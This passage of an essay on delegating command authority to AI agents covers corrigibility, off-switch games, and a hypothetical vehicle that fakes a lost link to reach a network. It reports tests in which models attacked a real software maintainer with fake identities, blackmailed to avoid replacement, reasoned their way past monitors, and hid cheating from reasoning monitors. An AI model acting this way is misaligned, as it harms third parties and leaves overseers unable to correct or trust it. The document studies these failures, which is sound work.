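These figures depend on the baseline, which is how similar researchers would expect independent models to be. If some questions are hard for everyone, models will fail on them together even if they have nothing else in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that choosing a different baseline can make the measured similarity almost disappear. None of these studies measured loyalty. Two companies' models could share errors because they learned from the same internet and still have quite different hidden aims.

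Begin and colleagues also gave ten copies different roles, such as sceptic and subject expert, which lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.60 to 0.44. Assigning roles is an easy way to get more varied advice, but it would probably do less to counter an aim the copies share, because a role changes how a copy approaches a question but not the underlying model.

An enemy can also exploit the similarity between agents built on one model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a single hostile prompt could trigger the same failure in all of them. A commander could then mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

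### Testing, replaying and recalling a model

The similarity between copies also helps an army find and repair their faults. Nichols compares this to a missile force that retests everyone after one officer's misconduct exposes a wider problem. Engineers who find a flaw in one copy can look for it in the weights that all the copies share. They can use activation probes, small programs that look for signs of a particular behaviour in the model's internal numbers, and then retrain the model.

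The strongest argument for trusting an AI subordinate is that the army can test it more thoroughly than a human officer. Testers can put a model through thousands of versions of the supply-road mission. They can return it to hour 30, with the flood and the refugees, and change only whether headquarters has its own camera there. If the AI treats the refugees worse when it thinks nobody is watching, the testers have learned something they could hardly find out about a captain. They can also keep the exact version that made a bad decision and study it for months, and the army can recall every copy it can still reach.

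Testers can check an AI model for ordinary errors more thoroughly than any army could test an officer. If the model passes 3,000 independent and realistic trials without a failure, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate in such conditions is below about 0.1%.

But this inference assumes that the model behaves in the field as it does in the trials. A system that can recognise a test can behave well in it and differently elsewhere, in which case the 3,000 passes show only how the model acts when it believes it is being tested. Passes by 1,000 copies would also not be 1,000 independent pieces of evidence of the model's loyalty, because the copies share the same weights.

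An officer can also behave well just for an inspection, but she would find it hard to keep up the act for twenty years among colleagues who eat with her and see her under fire. Inspecting a model's internal workings might get around the problem, since it does not rely on the model's outward behaviour. So far, though, a probe can detect only the kinds of behaviour that engineers have trained it to find. In the Anthropic experiment that Nichols cites, hidden behaviour survived safety training, so retraining may not always remove a fault.

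Nichols would accept this uncertainty, use foreign models only in operations where a single hidden fault would be survivable, and look for flaws there. This is prudent and would expose many faults that appear at random. But a disloyal system that understood its situation might behave perfectly in such operations and wait for one that mattered more.

### How much a good record proves

If the AI on the supply road has delivered its 40 fuel trucks every day for six months, the colonel has excellent evidence that it is reliable on this road, but less evidence that it is reliable elsewhere. Filler describes an algorithm trained in cities that correctly flags certain behaviour as hostile there, but also flags it in the countryside, where civilians behave that way as they go about their day.

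The record may provide almost no evidence about loyalty. Suppose the colonel initially thought there was a 1% chance that the AI was disloyal. If a disloyal AI would also have delivered the trucks, to keep its access to the network, each delivery is equally likely whether or not the AI is loyal, so after six months his estimate should still be 1%.

Some missions would be more informative. Suppose on one of them the AI had a chance to take extra credentials, that a disloyal AI would have taken them half the time, and that the colonel would certainly have found out. If the AI left the credentials alone, his suspicion should fall to about 0.5%. After five such missions with the same result, it should fall to about 1 in 3,000. So evidence of loyalty has to come from occasions when disloyalty would have benefited the AI and someone would have discovered it.

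Ordinary operations do not reliably tempt an agent to be disloyal. The pilot units that Nichols proposes would provide some temptation, since they would test whether agents still carry out their commander's intent when cut off. But an agent that achieved its objective might also have done other things while it was cut off. To learn much about its loyalty, the unit would need records that the agent could not alter.

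Success also tends to make people less watchful. Neads and colleagues report that operators often come to rely too much on machines that appear reliable. When such a machine recommends a course of action, the operators' error rate begins to follow the machine's. Commanders are supposed to give more authority to subordinates who have shown competence and whose judgement they trust. A misaligned AI with an excellent record could therefore gain more latitude under the normal practice of mission command, without disobeying any order.

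## When a subordinate may depart from its orders

Mission command sometimes expects a subordinate to break an instruction in order to serve its purpose. Prince Friedrich Karl told of a general who rebuked an obedient staff officer, saying that the king had made him a staff officer so that he would know when to disobey. The prince did not explain the circumstances, so nobody can judge whether the general was right. As Stahel stresses in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, officers still had to obey the intention behind an order without exception. The staff officer had to notice when the order no longer served that intention, and then follow the intention. An army that gives this permission to an AI relies on it to judge that moment correctly and to share its commander's goals.

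### The 7% detour

Hepworth and colleagues included such a moment in their fictional casualty evacuation. A wounded soldier needs surgery at once, but enemy anti-aircraft weapons rule out a helicopter, so the commander puts him aboard a robot vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly covered one where debris may block the way, and a well-hidden one so steep that it might exhaust the batteries. The commander picks the partly covered route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a deviation adds more than 5% to the expected travel time, the vehicle must notify the commander "with a recommendation". Before it leaves, the vehicle repeats back the mission, the route and the main constraints.

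The fallen tree forces the vehicle to take a 7% detour, and its report fails to get through. The vehicle sends a second message saying that it is in a dead zone and is going ahead to save time. The commander receives this message when the vehicle is already partway round and approves the detour, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that the vehicle exceeded its limit without approval. They still count the episode as a success, because the vehicle served the commander's intent, which was to save the soldier's life, stay under cover and avoid delay. They think a good human subordinate would have done the same.

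On its own terms, the story supports them. If the journey takes an hour, the vehicle exceeded its limit by just over a minute. The order also required the vehicle to notify the commander but not to wait for an answer, and it did not cover a message that failed to arrive. A captain who waited beside the tree with a dying man because of that omission would have served her colonel badly.

However, the commander's approval is weaker evidence than it looks. By the time the commander approved, turning back would also have caused a delay, so the commander no longer faced the choice that the vehicle had faced at the tree. Everything the commander knew about the tree and the soldier's condition also came from the vehicle.

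A misaligned vehicle could use the same permission. Suppose it wants access to a computer network at a depot off the route. It drives into a valley with no reception, reports a fallen tree and passes the depot on its way round. The soldier arrives four minutes late, and the commander approves the detour. The vehicle gained its extra freedom by losing contact and judging that the intent favoured going on, but it could arrange the loss of contact and lie about its reasons for the judgement. If an AI's latitude grows whenever its link fails, a disloyal AI has a reason to lose the link, much as Steinmetz hid the location of his headquarters to keep his freedom.

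A vehicle trying to take more time than its commander would allow might not even need to lose contact. In the story, the vehicle had already added 2 to 3% to its travel time by slowing down to raise less dust. The order does not make clear whether the 5% limit applies to each change or to their total, so a vehicle could make several changes of 4% and report none of them.

### Accepting correction

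AI researchers call an AI corrigible if it accepts correction from the people responsible for it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four minimum requirements. The AI must at least tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help with them. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least report the fault. It must also preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes itself or creates other agents, and those agents must be corrigible too.

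The initiative the Prussian general wanted is compatible with corrigibility if the subordinate departs only from instructions about the task. The captain can move a platoon from where the colonel placed it and still report truthfully and come back when he recalls her. The 5% limit is a harder case because it both restricts the delay and brings the commander into the decision. Going ahead without the commander matters much more than the extra minute. A corrigible vehicle would treat losing contact in the dead zone as the failure of a safety measure. Before taking the detour, it might reverse a short distance to where its last message got through, if the soldier's condition allowed.

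Soares and colleagues explain that developers cannot expect corrigibility by default, because an AI with almost any aim will achieve more of it by staying switched on and keeping that aim. Developers could reward the AI for shutting down when told to, but Soares and colleagues proved that the size of the reward causes trouble. Suppose an AI scores 10 for completing its mission. If it scores only 4 for obeying a recall, it gains by preventing the recall, perhaps by hiding bad news. If it scores 15, it gains by provoking one, perhaps by doing something alarming. If it scores 10, it is indifferent to a recall and has no reason to do either, but it also has no reason to repair the radio it would need to receive one.

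They also doubt that penalties for deception would help, because an AI that still wanted to mislead its programmers would look for methods that the definition of deception had missed. A commander who adds prohibitions to a mission order one at a time has the same problem.

Thorstad (2026) is less worried. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, he argues that the theorems in this field need substantial extra assumptions to show that dangerous AIs would be hard to shut down. One theorem, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, shows that an agent that expects to do better by staying on will reliably prevent its own shutdown. The proof assumes that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with its shutdown button, not about the interference itself. Many officers do care about how they get their results, and would not cut a telephone wire to avoid an unwelcome order even if they expected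 that doing so would win the battle.

Thorstad also gives the example of his dog, which drops something disgusting when asked, although it would rather eat it. An AI might likewise prefer to continue its mission until someone tells it to stop, and then prefer to stop. That would be enough while the commander can reach the AI, but if communications fail, even an obedient AI will continue its mission because it never receives the order to stop.

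### When it pays to ask

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions under which an AI would have an incentive to let people stop it. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a human decides whether to allow it. The robot's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the game as a model of an agent that can defer a decision to a supervisor, so the game also fits an AI subordinate with a commander.

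Let *U* be the value of the action to the human, and let stopping be worth 0. A competent human allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Waiting is then worth E[max(*U*, 0)], where E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. A robot that decides alone can only choose the better of acting and stopping on average, which is worth max(E[*U*], 0). The first quantity is never smaller than the second:

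E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

Suppose the AI in charge of the supply road considers sending a convoy down a forest track. It thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the colonel would welcome this (*U* = +10) and a 0.4 probability that he needs the track clear for ambulances (*U* = −10). Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Asking first has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the colonel stops the convoy whenever it would do harm.

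The table adds a disloyal AI that gains 5 from sending the convoy, whatever the colonel wants.

| Choice | Value to the colonel and to a loyal AI | Value to the disloyal AI |
|---|---|---|
| Send the convoy at once | 2 | 5 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a competent colonel | 6 | 3 |

If the radio fails, neither AI can ask. The loyal one does best to send the convoy, but it is 4 worse off than if it could ask, so it should accept up to that much in delay or fuel to restore contact. If the colonel's controls had forced the disloyal AI to ask, losing the radio raises its expected gain from 3 to 5. How hard an AI tries to restore contact is therefore some evidence of its loyalty, provided it does not know that anyone is measuring its effort.

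Real commanders make mistakes, especially when they are tired and have only a two-line message to go on. The loyal AI should ask only if the colonel is less likely to be wrong about the convoy than it is. If it is 60% confident, it should defer to a colonel who errs less than 40% of the time, but if it is 99% confident, it should defer only to one who errs less than 1% of the time. A completely certain AI gains nothing by asking even a perfect colonel and does worse by asking one who might be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that should not let the toddler it is taking to preschool switch it off.

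Such confidence is dangerous when the AI is mistaken about what its commander wants, because it may sincerely be trying to serve him and still see no reason to let him correct it. A misaligned AI that is certain of its own aims has even less reason to defer, since asking the commander would teach it nothing about those aims. It might still defer to avoid being caught, but that motive disappears when it expects nobody to find out.

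Developers could make an AI more deferential by making it less certain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes it less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. A mission order leaves many actions open, so making an AI deferential may reduce its usefulness most under mission command. They also note that an AI with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from that source, and then decide for itself.

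Later writers found more gaps. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that an AI might not value learning, or might not be certain to learn what people prefer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Carey showing that an AI with mistaken beliefs about human values or rationality can resist correction even though its designers built it on this model. The same paper gives a more hopeful argument from AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano that training which rewards deference could plausibly make corrigibility stable. If so, developers might not need to get the AI's uncertainty exactly right.

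### A loyal AI may also act without asking

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows, but colonels rarely know everything their captains know. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that the result changes when the human lacks some of the robot's information. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files. The assistant knows whether the code suits the old or the new version of an operating system, while the human knows only which version the computer runs. All four combinations of code and operating system version are equally likely.

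| Computer | Old-style code | New-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on the old version, where the code might crash the computer, and agree on the new one. This is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old-style code without asking, since the worst that code can do is fail harmlessly, and asks only about new-style code. Asking less often is better here even though the assistant wants exactly what the human wants and the human makes no errors of reasoning.

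Here the assistant uses something like disciplined initiative, acting alone when it knows that a mistake would do little harm and asking when a mistake would do serious harm. A commander therefore cannot treat every unapproved action as a sign of disloyalty, and a misaligned AI can hide among loyal ones that sometimes act without asking. Better communication does not reliably solve this problem. Garber and colleagues proved that the human can safely make every decision if the assistant can pass on everything it observes. But allowing only limited messages, or giving the human more information, can sometimes make it best for the assistant to ask less often.

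### Breaking rules and refusing orders

Nichols is right that, in ordinary speech, only something able to break a rule can respect it, since nobody says that a padlock respects its owner. But an agent can be able to break a rule without having permission to. The colonel respects the captain partly because the captain could sell the unit's fuel and does not. A capable agent will be able to break many rules whether or not anyone wants it to, so its ability is no reason to give it more discretion.

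Unlawful orders are a better reason to let an AI disobey. Soldiers have a duty to refuse a plainly unlawful order, such as an order to shoot prisoners. This duty protects people from a commander who orders a crime, because he needs others to carry it out. If he had agents that obeyed every order, he could commit the crime without anyone else's consent.

The White House memorandum defines the chain of command as existing "to accomplish a lawful objective". On a natural reading, an AI could therefore refuse an order to shoot prisoners and still respect the chain of command. The memorandum also requires AI systems to comply with the law, but it makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties and contains no rule about when an AI should refuse an order.

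Refusal is easier to reconcile with corrigibility than initiative is. An AI that declines to fire, explains why and lets its commander switch it off has taken no power for itself. If it locked the commander out of the guns, it would be taking control from him. This might prevent a murder, but the AI might also have misunderstood a sound officer, and a misaligned AI could give the same justification for seizing control.

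For that reason, an AI's duty to refuse should not extend to orders to stop, report or hand over control. Otherwise, the AI on the supply road could claim that replacing it was unlawful because wounded soldiers would die if the convoys failed. But if a commander criminally ordered the evacuation vehicle to halt and abandon its casualty, the vehicle would have to obey. It could send its objection to a lawyer or a higher headquarters, though help might come too late.

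Nichols would let engineers remove a model's built-in refusals and train it on the law of war. Tests of the retrained model should include unlawful orders as well as lawful missions, because a model that carried out every order would have lost refusals that the army needs.

### Three rules for an AI that is cut off

The simplest rule for an AI that loses contact is to stop. At the fallen tree, this could kill the soldier. An enemy who learned of the rule could also halt every such vehicle in range with a jammer. Stopping may itself be unsafe, since a convoy that halts on open ground is an easy target and a drone cannot simply stop in the air. Soares and colleagues acknowledge that defining a safe shutdown is a difficult problem. But under this rule, a disloyal AI gains nothing by losing the link, as long as something outside its control enforces the stop. For example, the vehicle's motor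 controller could require a fresh signal from headquarters every few minutes.

A less drastic rule lets the AI continue only with actions its commander has already approved. The commander could have told the vehicle to switch to the steep, hidden route if debris blocked the covered one. Planning these alternatives takes time, which is scarce when a soldier is bleeding, and approvals go out of date. A road that was empty when the commander approved it may have filled with refugees or friendly troops. If nobody foresaw the problem, the AI still has to stop.

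This rule can be worthwhile even if the commander does not foresee everything. In the convoy example, suppose there is a probability *q* that the colonel considered the forest track beforehand and gave the right instruction for each case, and that the AI stops if he did not. The rule is then worth 6*q*. A loyal AI that acts on its own estimate achieves 2, so prior approval does better once *q* exceeds one third.

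Nichols prefers to let agents act on intent when they are cut off. This rule would get the soldier to surgery, and it is the only one of the three that lets an AI respond to something nobody foresaw. But it makes coordination harder, because other units do not know what the AI has decided. The vehicle's detour might take it through an area that friendly artillery crews believe is empty. Israel's brigades had this problem in 1956, although they were all loyal.

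Possible disloyalty further reduces the value of letting the AI act on intent. Suppose the colonel thinks there is a 1% chance that the AI on the road is disloyal and would use its freedom to cause a loss of *L*. Letting it act on intent is then worth 0.99 × 2 − 0.01*L*, which is worse than stopping once *L* exceeds 198, about 20 times the harm of an honest mistake with the convoy. A vehicle carrying one casualty could hardly do that much damage, but an agent with offensive tools inside a military network might.

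An army could set different rules for different actions by an AI. It could let a vehicle that has lost contact choose its route and speed according to the commander's intent, but allow it to use force, new credentials or further agents only as the commander had approved. The AI would never be permitted to disable its communications link, recorder or off switch. Under these rules, the vehicle could still take its detour, but it would have to keep trying to contact the commander and could not connect to the depot's network on the way.

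This arrangement would suit the evacuation vehicle better than ECHOTRIBBLE, the Army's planned agent for attacking computer networks. The agent may need new credentials and more copies of itself to complete its mission, and it may be out of contact when it needs them. Its commander would have to set limits on both before it entered the network, and accept that some missions would fail because those limits were too low.

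## How AI agents have behaved when given broad goals

How much freedom a commander can give an AI to act on intent depends on how agents use that freedom. No public record shows a fielded military AI abusing delegated command, so the evidence comes from tests. Most were civilian, and a few reached real people.

An agent that goes wrong under a broad goal may be incompetent, a problem that better training or a second opinion can often fix. It may pursue its assigned goal so hard that it overrides limits its commander took for granted. Or it may be pursuing a different goal. Researchers have documented incompetence and overzealousness many times. The evidence of agents pursuing a different goal is thinner and comes from contrived scenarios.

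### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. According to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, its standard practice at the time, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards used on Anthropic's public models. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

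In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. It then created fake accounts to press the project to accept the code, and tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants. A human maintainer spotted and rejected the code. AISI (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the model was still pressing the maintainers when it reached its limit on how much text it could process.

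The testers' instructions made this more likely. They mistakenly prohibited the intended route into the network, which Anthropic thinks made success by permitted methods "very difficult, if not impossible". Mythos 5 tried the permitted methods first and failed. The instructions listed some excluded targets, but no list can name every third party on the internet. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that nobody had told the models to stay off the internet. A captain whose orders ruled out every workable approach would normally tell her colonel. Mythos 5 instead looked for another way in and found one through a third party's software.

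The model pursued its assigned goal overzealously. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's investigation of the run, says the model was probably trying to complete its task, though its motives are hard to analyse. AISI still considers this an alignment failure, because it expects an aligned model to respect the limits on its work. Anthropic called the fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had never before seen a model manipulate real people in this way.

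Other developers' tests also went wrong in 2026, for different reasons. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the common failure was a lack of monitoring. AISI has since committed to running such evaluations without internet access until it has stronger controls.

### What the replays changed

Järviniemi and colleagues reran the worst case to find out what would have stopped Mythos 5. A long run produces more text than a model can process at once, so software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers edited the summary from the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. Each edit added evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider or that the internet connection was real. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another AI with no internet access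 simulated the outside world. They tested nine different numbers of edits, from 0 to 16, and ran the model 25 times with each.

With all 16 edits in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Still, the explicit prohibition usually stopped the attack, which a large amount of evidence about the victim had failed to do.

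The researchers also stopped the model at the same point and questioned it. After about four edits, on average, it was more likely than not to answer that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet when they let it continue the task, it attacked as often as before. Under mission command, a subordinate should work out from the facts what the commander would forbid. Mythos 5 could do this when asked, so a colonel who demanded a backbrief at that point would probably have heard the right answer, but the model's conclusion did not determine what it did.

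Five of the other six models in this comparison also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Only Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 never attacked. The result depends partly on what the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between the models' answers and actions in three cases: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

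Bot Mutiny reports the results of Anthropic's own replays. Starting from early points in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. This fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" had built up.

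The results of the two sets of replays are fairly compatible, because AISI's began when the attack was already prepared. A reminder of possible harm may work before a model commits to a plan but do little afterwards. Another difference is that AISI edited a summary, while Anthropic's most effective change was to what were apparently the model's own thoughts, which may influence it more.

Anthropic also replayed the run with newer models, which started the attack less often. According to Bot Mutiny, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an internal research model each did so in no more than 13% of replays. However, they were continuing a record that Mythos 5 had produced, and might have acted differently if they had done the task from the start. AISI ran the original test and Anthropic built the model, so neither is a neutral judge, but AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

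### Eight models in a hundred exercises

To see whether Mythos 5 was unusual, Järviniemi and colleagues also wrote 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and ran eight models through them, between 200 and 500 times each. Every run opened by summarizing failed attempts and clearly stating the permitted target. The researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

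| Model | Runs in which it tried | Main stated reason when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

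GPT-5.5 never attacked an outsider, but its stated reason was mostly that an attack would be difficult, so it might behave differently if attacking were easier. Opus 4.8's rate is probably too low, because it reached its text limit before the exercise ended in 153 of its 200 runs.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not predicted this pattern. Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, but in these exercises Mythos 5 attacked outsiders more than seven times as often. Opus 4.8's shortened runs explain some of that gap, but a commander who had relied on the general rating would still have been badly surprised by how Mythos 5 behaved on this kind of mission.

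It is unclear whether more capable models overreach more. Järviniemi and colleagues note that attack rates rose with capability from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 through GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, perhaps because practical barriers stopped the weaker models. AISI separately analysed cheating in cyber evaluations and found that every model sometimes cheated, but saw no clear trend with capability. It concluded that training methods substantially affect this behaviour. The low rates of the newest Anthropic models also suggest this, if those rates are genuine.

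These test results may not show how the models would behave in real use, because a model that recognises a test of its conduct may behave better than usual. A model that decides the people and computers around it are fake may also do things it would avoid if they were real, and the test will then make it look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so its 32% result is hard to interpret. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. The newer Anthropic models raised it far more often, and the researchers cannot tell whether these models have better aims or are better at spotting tests.

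Models also sometimes mistake real work for a simulation. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI found signs that one of its models had made this mistake in 0.76% of the company's own internal work. An AI subordinate that made it in the field would treat a battle as an exercise.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected it. Because Claude had been misinformed, these cases are weaker evidence of disregard for limits than the AISI run, where nobody had told the model that the maintainer was simulated.

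After finding these cases, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and a second scan of those found no other case as severe. Such incidents therefore seem rare across all of a model's work, although the AISI result shows they can be common in a particular kind of task.

Järviniemi and colleagues studied only cybersecurity exercises, but less serious overreach has occurred elsewhere. Bot Mutiny cites an Axios report that Claude bypassed a paywall to collect aggregate vote counts for an internal statistics project at Anthropic. Nobody had asked it to do this, but the data presumably helped with the project, so this again looks like too much zeal.

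### Goal conflict and threatened replacement

The best-known evidence of AI agents pursuing a different goal from their organization's comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). The study placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, gave them harmless business goals and let them read and send email. It varied whether the company's plans conflicted with the agent's goal and whether the company was about to replace the agent. In one scenario, the agent could delay its replacement by blackmailing an executive.

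Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 96% of runs when it faced both a goal conflict and replacement. Models that faced neither almost never did harm, but either one alone was enough to make some models misbehave. Explicitly forbidding the harmful acts made them less frequent but did not eliminate them. The instruction "DO NOT ATTACK" later had a similar effect on Mythos 5's attacks.

The agents' behavior under these two pressures suggests different aims. An agent that harms its company because the company has changed direction is still pursuing a goal that someone assigned to it. A German general made a similar mistake when he stuck to his old objective after the plan had changed. An agent that resorts to blackmail only to avoid replacement comes closer to having an aim of its own, since nobody had told it to stay in service.

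The scenarios were artificial, however. The researchers had left the agents few alternatives and put the compromising information where the agents would find it, so a model may have been continuing what it took to be a story. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. The difference could mean that tests understate the danger, but because the researchers did not control what the model believed, it could also mean that the model had worse aims only in the runs where it took the scenario seriously.

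AISI later tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed case of sabotage. This is some evidence that the models were not secretly working against their users, but it is weaker than a clean result in a capability test. As AISI observes, it is much harder to find out whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity than to find out what it can do.

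### Whether an agent's own account can be relied on

A commander who cannot watch an agent may hope to read its reasoning instead, since many models write out their thoughts before they act. These notes were essential to the AISI investigation, but they were misleading in a consistent way.

Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the maintainer was real and found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the answers. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. It also argued that a proper exercise would never target an outsider, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. Every invalid argument favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the attack to continue. A lack of ability does not explain these arguments,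 because Mythos 5 produced more of them than less capable Anthropic models did.

The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". In one set of replays, they asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. As the task went on, it became more likely to answer that he was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. Its view of the situation shifted towards conclusions that would help it complete the mission. The researchers suspect that training had rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its tasks, but they do not have enough information about Anthropic's training to determine whether this is true.

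Such reasoning can also mislead an AI monitor. In one of Anthropic's earlier incidents, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's attack, because the model's notes made it look legitimate. In other runs, the notes contained little for a monitor to find. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs in AISI's replays contained any explicit thought about harm to real people.

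Training can make an agent disclose even less of its intentions in its written reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks, where it sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without writing working code. A second model read its reasoning and flagged any plan to cheat, and the researchers penalised the flagged reasoning. Under strong pressure of this kind, the model learned to hide its intention to cheat but still cheated often. The researchers therefore advise developers against putting strong training pressure directly on a model's written reasoning.

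The OpenAI result concerns cheating on an assigned task, so it is not evidence of a hidden goal. The model did not need to intend to deceive anyone, because the training favoured notes that left out the cheating. An army that trained its agents to write reassuring reports could unintentionally produce the same effect, making the agents' conduct harder to judge even as their reports looked better.

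Even so, Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood the incident at all without the notes. The notes are most useful as leads that an investigator can check against what the agent did, and an admission in them deserves more weight than an excuse.

### AI on a military staff

Military experiments have mostly used language models as advisers. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 that used Donovan, a Scale AI system running OpenAI's GPT-4o.

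On 18 July, officers on a course for theatre army staffs played a game set in the Pacific. The organisers had discouraged one team from using AI at the outset because earlier experiments had gone badly, but the team started using an AI system, Donovan, as soon as the rules allowed. Donovan's first plan looked sound but ignored the limits on the team's resources. The officers noticed the flaw about half an hour into play, but one still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

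In the other exercise, on 1 July, Army strategists drafted American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. The strategists also failed to consider Taiwan, and Donovan never suggested that they should. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot come up with an unprecedented explanation for a novel situation, and that mission command is therefore unsuited to automation.

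The first exercise is a good example of incompetence made worse by misplaced trust. The second supports much less than Wilcox and Metcalf conclude from it. The model missed Taiwan, but so did the students, and neither the scenario nor their papers mentioned it. One omission by a model released in 2024 cannot establish a limit on all later models. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and the AI did not command anything in either exercise, so the results do not show what it would do with delegated authority.

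In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. This is worrying if the models would judge real crises the same way. But each model played a head of state with no superior, so the games could not show whether a model would keep to a superior's intent. The models may also have chosen nuclear strikes simply as a good way to win a game with no real victims.

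### What testers can establish about a command agent

The Pentagon is already buying AI agents for command posts. In June 2026 it announced Agent Network, which will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options, and promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices to find out how much confidence such promises justify.

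Richard and colleagues describe the case for fielding a system as a claim, some evidence and an argument that connects the two. For example, an army might claim that an AI can run a supply road, offer 500 successful trials as evidence, and argue that the trials resemble the real road closely enough for their results to carry over. Richard and colleagues think the case for an agent usually fails at the argument. The trials may be real and the claim reasonable, but the agent in the field may no longer match the one that passed the trials.

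Established testing makes eight assumptions, all of which are weaker for AI agents. Testers assume that they can define the range of a system's possible behaviour and the range of its inputs, so that a sample can represent the rest, and that they know which other systems it will connect to. They assume that it will behave much the same when they repeat a trial, keep the same objective, and change little enough for old results to remain valid. They also assume that parts which work separately will work together, and that a human can supervise the system.

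An agent chooses its own sources and tools, accumulates memories and may create further agents after it has been approved. Small variations also compound, because each step becomes the starting point for the next. In the replays of Mythos 5, for example, an objective went beyond its tested bounds when an attack on a simulated network became an attack on a stranger.

Richard and colleagues do not conclude that testing is useless. Armies can still support narrower claims, provided the methods mature:

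- **A bounded mission.** Testers could show that the AI handles this kind of road, with these vehicles, for up to 72 hours. The result would not cover a city or a longer mission.
- **The whole course of action.** They could judge each step the AI takes as well as the outcome. A test that counted only captured flags would have scored a successful attack through the maintainer as a pass.
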